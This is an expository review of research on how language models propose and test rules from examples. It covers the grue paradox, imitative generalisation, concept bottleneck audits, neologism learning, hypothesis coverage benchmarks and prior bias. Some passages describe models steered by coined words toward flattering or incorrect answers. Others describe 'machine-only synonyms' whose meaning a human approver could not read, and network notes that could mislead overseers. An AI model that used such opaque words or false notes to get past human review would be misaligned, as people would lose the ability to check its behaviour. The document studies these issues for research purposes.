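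Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Let *bleen* mean the reverse of grue, so that a thing is bleen if it is blue when examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would think the hidden date was in "green", because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen".

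A prior that favours short descriptions doesn't settle which rule is more plausible, because a description's length depends on the vocabulary. In English, "green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue" is six words longer than "green", so if each word divides a rule's plausibility by about 2.7, "green" starts out about 400 times as plausible. In the vocabulary where "grue" is a basic word and "green" has to be defined from "grue" and "bleen", the same prior makes "grue" 400 times as plausible as "green".

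Computer scientists often reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A rule's length in one programming language can exceed its length in another by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, and enough data will outweigh that amount. This argument helps little when someone is learning from four examples, and not at all in Goodman's case, because the two rules agree on all the data anyone can collect before 2030.

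Goodman's solution was that "green" is better *entrenched*. People have used it in many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Other philosophers, including W. V. Quine and David Lewis, appealed instead to natural kinds or natural properties, which group things that really are alike.

Critics of entrenchment object that it only describes people's habits and gives no reason to expect those habits to produce true predictions. This is a serious problem for a scientist predicting the colour of emeralds, but much less so for a learner inferring what a person meant, because the person has the same habits. Someone who labels emeralds for a machine means green, not grue, whatever emeralds look like in 2030. Language models learn their vocabulary from people's writing, which is a good reason to let them propose the rules.

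### One sentence, several extensions

A short English rule often doesn't specify exactly which cases it covers. For example, "numbers around 20" has no exact limits. When Ellis's system translates the phrase into Python, the program could reasonably accept 15 to 25, which is 11 numbers, or 10 to 30, which is 21. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 are about 13 times as probable under the narrower range, so the choice also affects how well the rule scores against other rules. The system keeps only one translation, so the result doesn't show that others were possible.

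Averaging over many rules softens these cut-offs. Ellis also suggests that a neural network could compare the English rule with each case directly, which would allow fuzzier judgements.

Rules that sound precise can have the same problem. To show the model Codex how to translate rules about shapes, Ellis supplied a function for "the same color as the majority of objects". The function counts the yellow, green and blue shapes and picks the colour with the highest count. If two of four shapes are green, one is yellow and one is blue, no colour has a majority, but the function picks green. If two are green, two are yellow and one is blue, it picks yellow, simply because yellow comes first in its list of colours. Another of these functions checks whether a shape is "smaller than every yellow object". If the group has no yellow objects, it accepts every shape, whereas many people would probably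 say that none qualifies. (Ellis used a different prompt, without these functions, to test the two new colour concepts.)

Most of these choices are defensible, but the English sentence doesn't show them. An easy safeguard would be to translate each sentence into code several times and run all the programs on the same cases. If their outputs differ, either the sentence is ambiguous or one of the translations is wrong.

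### Searching for a text that people find plausible

One proposal from AI safety research relies much more heavily on text. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, worries that a neural network trained on one set of data will generalise to different data in ways that no person would choose. The proposed remedy is to search for a text *z* that maximises

log Prior(*z*) + the sum of log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) over all labelled examples (*x*, *y*)

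Prior(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the text. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability the person gives to label *y* for case *x*, assuming the text is true. The formula is the logarithm of a prior times a likelihood, as in Ellis's scoring, but here both terms come from human judgement. Nobody could make these judgements for every text and case, so models learn to imitate people's answers.

People then read the best text and use it to label a random sample of the new cases, and a final model learns from those labels how to label the rest. People therefore use the text to generalize from the old data to the new, and the model only has to imitate them on cases like those in its training data.

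Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrates the idea with dog breeds. The labellers don't know the breeds. All the huskies in the labelled photographs are on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. Two texts fit the labelled photographs equally well. One describes a husky as "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and the other describes husky photographs as having many white pixels in the bottom half. People find the first far more plausible, so the search should select it, and a labeller who reads it will recognise a husky on grass.

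The argument works only if the two texts fit the labels about equally well. With enough data, a shortcut that is only slightly easier to apply will become more probable than a sensible description. Suppose that a breed is hard to describe, so labellers who read about the fluffy dog give the right label a probability of only 90%, while those who read about white pixels give it 99%. Each photograph then adds about 0.095 to the white-pixel text's lead in log-likelihood. To remain more probable, the description of the dog would need a prior about 14,000 times as high with 100 photographs, and about 10<sup>41</sup> times as high with 1,000.

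Barnes has similar doubts about text. Explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples. A blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to go through each photograph pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are. Most people are good at vision, but it is much less clear how anyone could follow instructions about how proteins fold. Christiano thinks that text can in principle express whatever is needed, provided that AI systems help people work through it, but that the text may have to be many orders of magnitude longer than the network.

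Barnes therefore considers replacing the text with a neural network plus notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People could run the network instead of following endless instructions, and use the notes to judge whether it works sensibly. But the notes may be false. A snow detector labeled "husky" fits the training photographs as well as a real husky detector. Barnes hopes people would reject the notes if they saw that snow alone could trigger the "husky" detector, but it is unclear whether anyone could understand a large network well enough to notice this. Christiano later commented that *z* might have to look much like the weights of a neural network, and that the proposal may in some sense only restate the original problem.

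### When the label and the detector disagree

False notes are a problem in *concept bottleneck models*, which first score a picture on named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then predict its category from the scores. The standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the 112 attributes that human annotators had marked as present or absent in each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Reported accuracies for concept bottleneck models are often above 70%.

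Much of the difference comes from visual information that has little to do with the named attributes. When a model could use the whole picture to score each attribute, its scores were enough to identify the species 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score could depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch.

Even these local scores often peaked on the wrong part of the bird. The usual training labels give every photograph of a species the same attributes, whether or not they are visible. When the model was trained on those labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model mostly used the head instead, because the head is a good clue to the species and the species determines all the labels. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

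A single crowdworker annotated each photograph and sometimes made mistakes. An expert could also describe a bird much better than a checklist does, so the 37.5% is not a limit on what words can convey.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found an even more extreme mismatch. Models of a popular type were over 85% accurate on pictures from 100 categories when the "attributes" were random strings of letters or words from Roman law. In these models, one matrix, *W<sub>c</sub>*, turns image features *f*(*x*) into attribute scores, and another, *W<sub>f</sub>*, turns the scores into categories. The result, *W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub>f*(*x*), is the same as *Wf*(*x*) for a single matrix *W*, so if there are enough attributes, it makes no difference to accuracy what they are.

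Adding a nonlinear step to the calculation of the scores makes the choice of attributes matter, and irrelevant attributes then lower accuracy by roughly 25 points. With relevant attributes, the model with this step scored 82.3%, against 91.3% for a classifier that used the same image features directly. On pictures of places, the figures were 33.6% and 47.3%. The gap was less than half a point with the best image features tested and extra training to imitate the direct classifier. This small gap may understate how much the words leave out, because the scores may still carry information that the attributes' names don't describe.

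Captions provide a stricter test because the classifier receives only text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) had a model write five captions for each picture, removed the category names, and trained a second model to classify the pictures from the captions. The table compares the second model's accuracy with that of HybridCBM, a 2025 model that uses image features.

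| Pictures | Captions only (%) | With image features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Birds | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| Flowers | 84.2 | 99.2 |

The two systems use different underlying networks, so small differences mean little. The loss seems largest for flowers, perhaps because the exact form of a petal is hard to put into words. On birds, the captions did about twice as well as the annotators' checklist, which suggests free description conveys much more. But the captioning model may also have recognised some species and described their typical features from memory. A useful test would be whether a person could identify the birds from the same captions.

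### Concepts that lack a word

If no word exists for a concept, people can coin one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems divide up the world differently and need new words to communicate. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but the description could be too long to be useful. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time and couldn't form "houseboat".

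The chess program AlphaZero provides the best example of unnamed concepts. Researchers found patterns in its play that human players didn't know, and taught these patterns to four top grandmasters by showing them positions and AlphaZero's moves. People can evidently learn some concepts from examples before anyone has a word for them.

A coined word is useful only to those who have learned it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word with a recently coined word of similar meaning nearly halved machine translation performance on average.

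Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, by training only the list of numbers that represents each word. The training data were 2,100 requests that used the new word, each paired with an answer that had the property the word stood for, such as being one sentence long. They then asked Gemma about the word, had a stronger model condense Gemma's replies into a description, and replaced the word in the request with that description. They also tried replacing it with single words that Gemma offered as synonyms.

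The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its usual answers towards the training examples. A score of 100% means that Gemma's answers matched the examples.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
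| Refuses | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A long description worked nearly as well as the new word on average, and a single existing word worked much less well. But this is weak evidence about concepts that lack words, because all seven properties are easy to name in English. The researchers had created the training answers by asking a model for each property in English. The description for "uses 'like' often" failed because it described the behaviour badly, although English can express it well.

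A better candidate for a concept with no existing word is whether Gemini, a stronger model, assigns an answer a higher probability than a given reference answer. Using a new word for this property succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for putting five examples in the prompt.

A description can also get the intended behavior from a model while meaning something quite different to a person. The description for incorrect answers asked for a tone either enthusiastic and slightly confused or unhelpful and brief, and it suggested random characters and misspellings. It produced even worse answers than the training examples, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that the concept was simply "incorrect".

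When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of another model's answers, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A candidate rule about "lack answers" could score well with another model as the judge, but a person who had to approve the rule would not know what it meant.

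## How many of the possible rules a language model proposes

A language model may never propose a concept, even one with a short, clear name in English. A model that sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 might propose only "even numbers" and "numbers up to 64", and miss "powers of two". Several rules can fit the same examples, and *coverage* is the share of those rules that the model proposes. Researchers have measured coverage on puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid rule, and have tried many ways to raise it.

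### The chance of drawing one particular rule

Suppose that each time a model writes a rule, it hits the intended one with probability *p*, and that the draws are independent. The chance that *n* draws include the intended rule at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.02, 50 draws find the rule about 64% of the time. But *p* differs from task to task, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) averages this formula's result over tasks instead of putting the average *p* into it. The table shows why this matters, using an average *p* of 0.02 in both columns.

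| Draws | *p* is 0.02 on every task | *p* is 0.04 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 43.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

In the right-hand column, extra draws never help with the second half of the tasks. The two cases look nearly the same after ten draws, so a small trial is little help in predicting what a large sample would achieve.

Sets of real tasks usually include many with a very small *p*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the concentration of tasks with *p* near zero is what makes the overall gains slow. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that if the failure rate is proportional to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, halving it takes 2<sup>1/*α*</sup> times as many draws. When *α* is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many draws, and quartering it takes sixteen times as many. If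 *p* were 0.02 on every task, each halving would take only about 34 additional draws.

A tiny *p* is hard to tell from zero. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, describe two puzzles that OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini failed to solve in more than 500 attempts each. These failures show only that *p* was probably below 0.6%. In one of the puzzles, the rule was to answer "false" for prime numbers and "true" for everything else. The researchers then had the model list concepts that might be relevant, such as "prime numbers", and used each concept as a hint. With these hints, the model solved both puzzles within 64 attempts. It could already write both rules, but was extremely unlikely to do so with the original prompt.

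### What happens when the rule is missing

Suppose that after 16, 8, 2 and 64 the list contains only "even numbers", which has 50 members, and "numbers up to 64", which has 64. With equal priors, the size principle favours "even numbers" by (64/50)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.7 to 1, so the weights are 73% and 27%. Both rules accept 24, so the learner gives it a probability of 100% and detects no ambiguity about 24, which is a mistake if the person meant powers of two. Adding "powers of two" to the list would give that rule more than 99.9% of the weight and cut the probability of 24 to about 0.05%.

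A question can make matters worse by leaving the learner certain of a wrong rule. The two listed rules give different answers for 23, so the learner might ask about it. The person truthfully answers "no", which eliminates "numbers up to 64" and leaves "even numbers" with all the weight, though it is also wrong. A question about 66 would have exposed the problem, but with only one rule left, the learner has no reason to ask it.

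### Measuring coverage against a complete list

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, built puzzles in three domains where a program can list every valid answer:

- In the causal puzzles, the model learns which parts of a system change when an experimenter disturbs one part. It proposes a diagram of arrows between the parts that would produce these effects.
- In the block puzzles, the model sees from above which squares of a grid have blocks on them, and proposes how high each stack is. Three stacks of up to three blocks allow 27 answers.
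- In the Boolean puzzles, the model learns whether each of two parents has a trait and whether the offspring has it. It proposes a logical expression that fits, such as "the mother and not the father".

The researchers measured *validity*, the share of proposals that fit the observations; *uniqueness*, the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal; and *recovery*, the share of all valid answers that the model finds. They usually asked the model for as many proposals as there were valid answers, so a perfect model would score 100% on all three.

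GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered every answer at the easiest level of each domain. The table shows the percentage of answers recovered at the hardest level.

| Model | Causal | Blocks | Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 47.4 |
| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
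| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

The share of valid answers that the top three models found fell to between 58% and 72% on a causal puzzle with 160 valid answers, and to between 65% and 79% on a block puzzle with 125. Every proposal was valid, so the models missed answers only because they repeated others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well handle larger sets of answers.

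On the hard Boolean puzzles, the stronger models made more invalid proposals than valid repeats. For GPT-5, 35% of proposals were invalid and about 17% were valid repeats. For Gemini, the figures were 48% and 5%. Only the weaker models had more repeats, including GPT-4o, with 32% invalid proposals and 54% valid repeats.

Most proposed rules were also invalid in *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *GEAR* gave each of nine models 1,500 problems based on list functions, small grids and similar tasks. On each problem, the model was asked for new rules until it had failed three times. A rule failed if it did not run, did not fit the examples or made nearly the same predictions as earlier rules. The models wrote 50,340 rules, of which 17,835 fitted the examples. If every run ended with its third failure, about 80% of the failures were rules that did not run or fit, and about 20% were repeats.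 Larger models did not reliably produce more varied rules. For example, among rules that fitted, those from Llama 3.3 70B were less varied than those from Gemma 2 9B.

The low Boolean scores overstate the risk of wrong predictions, because many of the expressions make identical predictions. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different functions. Chen and colleagues merge expressions that differ by simple rearrangement, such as "A and B" and "B and A", but still count "A" and "A and (A or B)" separately. In one test, 40 expressions fitted a single observation, but they could represent at most eight functions. GPT-4o found nine of the 40, which could in principle have covered every possible set of predictions. The expressions it missed might still matter to a scientist choosing between mechanisms, even if their predictions are the same. The study by He and colleagues avoids counting equivalent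 rules separately by treating a rule as a repeat if at least 80% of its predictions match those of earlier rules.

### Why sampling misses so many rules

Chen and colleagues explain low recovery with a simple bound. Suppose a model draws independently from the valid rules, and a few favourites, *K* in number, take up a share *α* of its draws. After *N* draws, the expected number of different rules is at most

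*K* + *N*(1 − *α*)

If a model draws only from 1,000 valid rules, and 10 of them get 99% of the draws, 500 draws will yield at most 15 different rules on average. Validity would then be 100%, but recovery would be at most 1.5%. More draws can't recover a rule that the model has no chance of drawing.

The prompts behind the scores above also included the model's earlier proposals, so this bound doesn't apply to them. Even if every valid rule were equally likely, independent sampling would recover only about 63% of 160 answers in 160 draws. GPT-5 and Gemini recovered 71% and 72%, and nearly all the answers on the smaller puzzles. Seeing their earlier answers evidently helped them avoid some repeats, but not all.

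The researchers also tested the models on real data about six yeast genes. The observations recorded whether yeast survived after biologists disabled one or two genes, and the task was to find every logical rule that fitted. Fewer rules remained valid as data accumulated, with the sharpest drop after an experiment in which disabling a particular pair of genes killed the cells. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered all the valid rules, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 85.7%, and the other three models produced none. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the same collapse they saw in the puzzles, but the weak models failed here by proposing invalid rules rather than by repeating valid ones. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the full set of valid rules probably had only seven members, too few to test coverage of a large set.

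### Getting a more varied list

Asking for more rules helps less than one might expect. On the hard Boolean puzzles, tripling the number of proposals raised recovery by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 but lowered it by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. Extra draws cannot remove rules already found, so the falls must come from variation between runs or the effect of a longer prompt. On list tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed to solve, Lee and colleagues found about three different programs in eight attempts and about eight in 32.

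Another simple remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Lee and colleagues found that this increased the number of distinct programs up to a point, but accuracy stopped improving at a temperature of about 1. At much higher temperatures, many answers were no longer usable code. On the Boolean puzzles, temperature did not consistently affect recovery.

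Giving the model hints worked better. Lee and colleagues' method has the model write one list of concepts, then propose a rule from each. A model rarely repeats itself within a single list, so the hints differ. With eight proposals per task, this raised average accuracy on four sets of tasks by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the model. With 32 proposals, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 52.0% when it wrote two rules for each of 16 concepts. Hints did not consistently help when the model made only one proposal, so the improvement seems to come from variety rather than better reasoning.

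Asking for variety can also lower the quality of the guesses. In one trial, *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) used a model's guesses to search a large catalogue for the right concept for each fact. The search found the concept for 73.5% of the facts with four ordinary guesses, and for 66.4% with four guesses from a prompt that demanded diversity. The diverse guesses overlapped less, but each was less likely to be right. A more elaborate prompt may not help either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, and found it no better than asking for all the answers in one list.

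Chen and colleagues also asked the models for expressions at one level of complexity at a time. With the usual prompt, none of the seven models had found any valid expression with more than three operators. With the new prompts, four models found some, and Grok 4 found 17% of them. But overall recovery improved for only four models, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. The method also chose how many proposals to request at each level using the true number of valid rules, which nobody would know in a real task.

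A system can instead show the model examples that its current rules get wrong. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* found that this produced quick gains but stalled after 10 to 15 rounds, while random examples kept producing improvements. The remaining errors increasingly overlapped with patterns that existing rules described, so they gave the model little basis for new rules.

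Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had three models propose solutions to open-ended research problems by looking for analogous problems in other fields (*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*). With ordinary prompts, 150 solutions to a problem were about as varied as six completely different ones, by a standard measure of diversity. Analogies raised the equivalent number to about 16. These problems have no single intended answer, so the result doesn't show that analogies would help a model find the rule somebody meant.

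Changing the training may do more than changing the prompt. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward, can narrow a model's range even if the rewards are fair. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for two answers with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*. If *a* is how far an answer's reward exceeds the average, the logarithm of *p<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>* changes at the rate

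*p<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*

Two valid rules with the same reward have the same *a*, so the one the model already writes more often becomes increasingly common relative to the other. This drift between equally good rules slows as invalid answers become rare and *a* approaches zero, although the paper calls collapse inevitable.

The remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's share of the current batch. If a rule makes up 12 of 16 answers, each copy gets a reward of 1.33 instead of 1. A rule that occurs once would get 16, but a cap limits this to 5 at the setting that worked best on the causal puzzles. After standard training, a model's recovery was 16% on the causal puzzles, 32% on the blocks and 10% on the Boolean rules. With the adjusted reward, it was 44%, 90% and 61%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, because this model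 had been trained on such puzzles. The method needs a checker that can score rules during training and recognise when two are the same.

### Repairing rules with symbolic search

A proposal that is nearly right can be a good starting point for a conventional search program. In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) tests this on *INDUCTION* (2026), an earlier benchmark by the same researcher. Each problem shows several small worlds of objects with properties and relations, and marks which objects belong to an unknown concept. The solver must write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world.

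The system works in up to six rounds:

1. A language model writes a formula, and a program finds every object that the formula misclassifies.
2. If there are errors, the program tries small edits. It adds conditions to exclude objects that the formula wrongly includes, and alternatives to include those it misses.
3. The system keeps the best formula so far and shows it to the model, with any remaining errors, in the next round.

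The comparison method repeats the original prompt for up to the same number of rounds. The new system fitted all the examples more often in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points. Batzoglou also tested the final formulas on new worlds. The table gives results in percent for five models on 64 hard problems, with repeated prompting first in each cell and the new system second.

| Model | Fits all the examples | Also correct on all new worlds |
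|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 → 89.1 | 29.7 → 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2 → 81.2 | 28.1 → 32.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.5 → 51.6 | 25.0 → 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0 → 34.4 | 15.6 → 18.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8 → 34.4 | 15.6 → 18.8 |

With Terra, the system fitted 16 more problems but got only three more right on new worlds. With Grok 4.5, it fitted nine more but got four fewer right there. Symbolic repair is good at finding a formula that fits, but most of the additional formulas were unintended rules, often long lists of special cases that happened to work in the worlds shown.

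A purely symbolic solver with templates designed for this benchmark did much better in this respect. It fitted only 28.1% of the 64 problems, but nearly nine in ten of its fitting formulas were also correct on new worlds, or 25.0% of all the problems. On a broader set of 300 problems, the solver fitted 59.7% and got 54.3% right on new worlds. The new system with DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted more, 67.3%, but got only 35.7% right on new worlds. The solver's templates favour compact formulas of the kind the benchmark uses, and few real tasks offer such guidance about the form of the answer. Still, each approach fitted problems that the other missed. Running a solver first and using the language model only on the problems it left unsolved raised the share of problems fitted by 2.2 to 11.5 percentage points and needed fewer calls to the model.

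### Signs that the right rule is missing

If every candidate fits badly, the right rule is probably absent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this test into a robot arm that learns how a person wants it to move a cup. For each possible objective *θ*, the robot assumes that the person chooses a movement *x* with probability proportional to

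exp(−*β* × cost of *x* under *θ*)

A high *β* means the person's movements are nearly ideal for that objective, and a *β* of 0 means they look random. Most systems fix *β* in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the objective, and can stop and ask for clarification if *β* is low for every objective it can represent.

In one example, the robot's possible objectives covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot spread its belief over all the objectives at the lowest values of *β*, which correctly indicated that none of them explained the demonstration well. When a real person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the estimate of *β* was moderately high and the robot identified the right objective. The test can therefore distinguish some imperfect demonstrations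 of a familiar goal from demonstrations of an unfamiliar one.

Bobu and colleagues point out that the test fails if a wrong objective explains the person's behaviour fairly well, and that this happens more often as the set of hypotheses gets richer. In the number game, the test can fail completely. If the list contained only "odd numbers" and "multiples of ten", neither rule would include any of the four examples, and the learner would know that a rule was missing. But "even numbers" includes all four. Its likelihood may look low, but it gives any other sequence of four even numbers the same likelihood, so the low value doesn't show that a rule is missing. The learner could suspect this because all four examples are powers of two, but it can notice that only if it thinks of the rule "powers of two".

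Language models often propose rules that fit every example but are wrong, because they can always add another exception to make a rule fit. In He and colleagues' tests, which showed a model at most four examples, about 80% of equally plausible rules would count as wrong when compared with the benchmark's answer.

An unusually long rule is a better warning sign. In Batzoglou's tests, every fitting formula that was no longer than the true one was correct on all the new worlds, compared with at most 1.7% of those with more than 25 extra components. A user wouldn't know the length of the true rule, but might reasonably be suspicious if the only rules that fit are much longer than anything a person would say. Shortening them isn't enough, though, because when two fitting formulas were both longer than the true one, the shorter was no more likely to be right. Checking length also wouldn't help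 with a rule as short as "even numbers".

How often proposals repeat helps show whether more draws would produce new ones. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies to facts in training data, uses the share of draws that occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next draw will be new. If half of a model's 64 proposals occurred only once, more draws would clearly produce new ones. The estimate can be far off for small samples. The paper's 95% bound on the error is 65 percentage points for 64 draws and 16 points for 1,000, although typical errors should be smaller. The estimate also covers only what this model would write with this prompt. If 40 proposals were "even numbers" and 24 were "numbers up to 64", the estimate would be zero, even though the model had not proposed "powers of two".

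A system can get a firmer guarantee by calibrating on tasks with known answers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) describes methods that use such tasks to decide when to stop sampling, so that the list contains a correct answer with, for example, 90% probability. If the model never proposes the right rule on half of the tasks, no number of samples can reach 90%. The guarantee is also an average over tasks like those used for calibration, so it may not hold for unusual concepts.

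## Biases the language model brings to its proposals

A language model is trained to continue text as people would, so it first writes the rules that people tend to write in similar situations and is more likely to miss unusual ones. This helps when the person who gives the examples has ordinary expectations. For example, most people who pick 16, 8, 2 and 64 probably mean powers of two.

The same habit is a problem when the intended rule is unusual. Suppose a hotel manager knows that one agency wrote all the hotel's fake reviews, and that its writers always mention a room number. The manager sorts some reviews into real and fake and asks a model for the rule. If the model's training text often described fake reviews as vague, the model may propose five rules about vagueness and never propose "mentions a room number".

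### Rules written without any examples

Taking away the examples is one way to separate a model's expectations from the evidence. Liu and colleagues did this on five tasks. The model had to describe X-rays that show pneumonia, genuine hotel reviews, funny jokes on Reddit, unhealthy comments in online conversations, and questions about pictures that lead GPT-4o to misjudge whether an object is present.

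They compared three ways of producing rules. In direct prompting, GPT-4o wrote five rules from 30 labelled examples. In iterative refinement, it also received its five best rules and their accuracy on separate labelled cases, and tried to improve them over three rounds. The third method was HypoGeniC, which writes new rules to explain the cases that the existing ones get wrong. They ran each method with and without examples in the prompt, and GPT-4o then classified new cases with one rule at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases it classified correctly, averaged over the five tasks.

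| Method | Best rule, no examples | Best rule, with examples | Average rule, no examples | Average rule, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.6 | 68.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.4 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 |

The examples made almost no difference. Two other models, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave similar results, though the researchers tested them only with direct prompting. Nine people who compared pairs of rules for three of the tasks slightly preferred rules written without examples. The examples didn't make the rules more original either. A language model rated the rules' novelty at 2.45 out of 5 with examples and 2.67 without.

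Labelled data helped in choosing among rules. Refinement raised the average rule's accuracy by four to five points, and even the "no examples" version of refinement used labelled cases to rank the rules.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment shows. People have written a great deal about pneumonia and fake reviews, so the model could draw on what it had learned in training. The prompt also described each task, which is the only reason GPT-4o could write rules about pneumonia without examples. A prompt with four numbers and no description lacks this information, and Ellis found that Codex guessed number concepts poorly when it had not seen the numbers. The experiment therefore shows that examples add little when the prompt names a familiar category, but not that models ignore examples when the prompt contains nothing else.

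### Reversing the labels

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that the prompt presented fake reviews as genuine and genuine ones as fake. The accuracy of the best rule fell only from about 69% to 65%. If GPT-4o had followed the reversed labels, its rules would have described the opposite category, and accuracy would have fallen to about 31%. When the prompt labeled each example individually instead of sorting the examples into two groups, accuracy fell only from 67.9% to 67.5%. Hotel reviews were the main exception, with nearly half of the predictions changing.

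A sensible learner might also have resisted the reversed labels, because each example was weak evidence. A rule that is right 65% of the time gets about 20 of 30 examples right, which favours it over its exact opposite by only about 260 to 1. A learner who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that fake reviews tend to be vague would still believe it after 30 reversed examples.

In an easier task, GPT-4o had to describe positive sentiment from six examples and say which ones supported its rule. Up to five of the six were replaced with negative texts. Over 50 runs, GPT-4o consistently avoided citing the negative ones, even when only one positive example was left. Many people would do the same and assume that somebody had mixed up the labels. This habit protects a system from labelling mistakes, but makes it hard to teach it a concept that really does go against expectations.

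Later studies disagree about whether examples can reverse the meaning of a label. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks and found that none learned the reversed meanings from a few examples in the prompt. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on some tasks. Small size alone therefore can't explain the failures. In both studies the models predicted labels and did not write rules.

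*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to rule-writing and uses a much newer model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default. The system looks for patterns in wildlife sightings. The model proposes a pattern and writes code to test it, and the system accepts the pattern only if it also holds in data set aside for checking. To see whether the model was just repeating textbook ecology, the researchers altered the data to reverse five well-known patterns. For instance, they moved 70% of fungi sightings to the spring, although fungi mostly fruit in autumn.

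The model kept proposing patterns from its own knowledge, and a shrinking share of its proposals came from looking at the data. The tests rejected most of the proposals, and only the reversed patterns passed. An outside check can evidently remove the false rules that a model's expectations produce. The check worked here partly because the model could inspect the data and so wrote some of the reversed rules.

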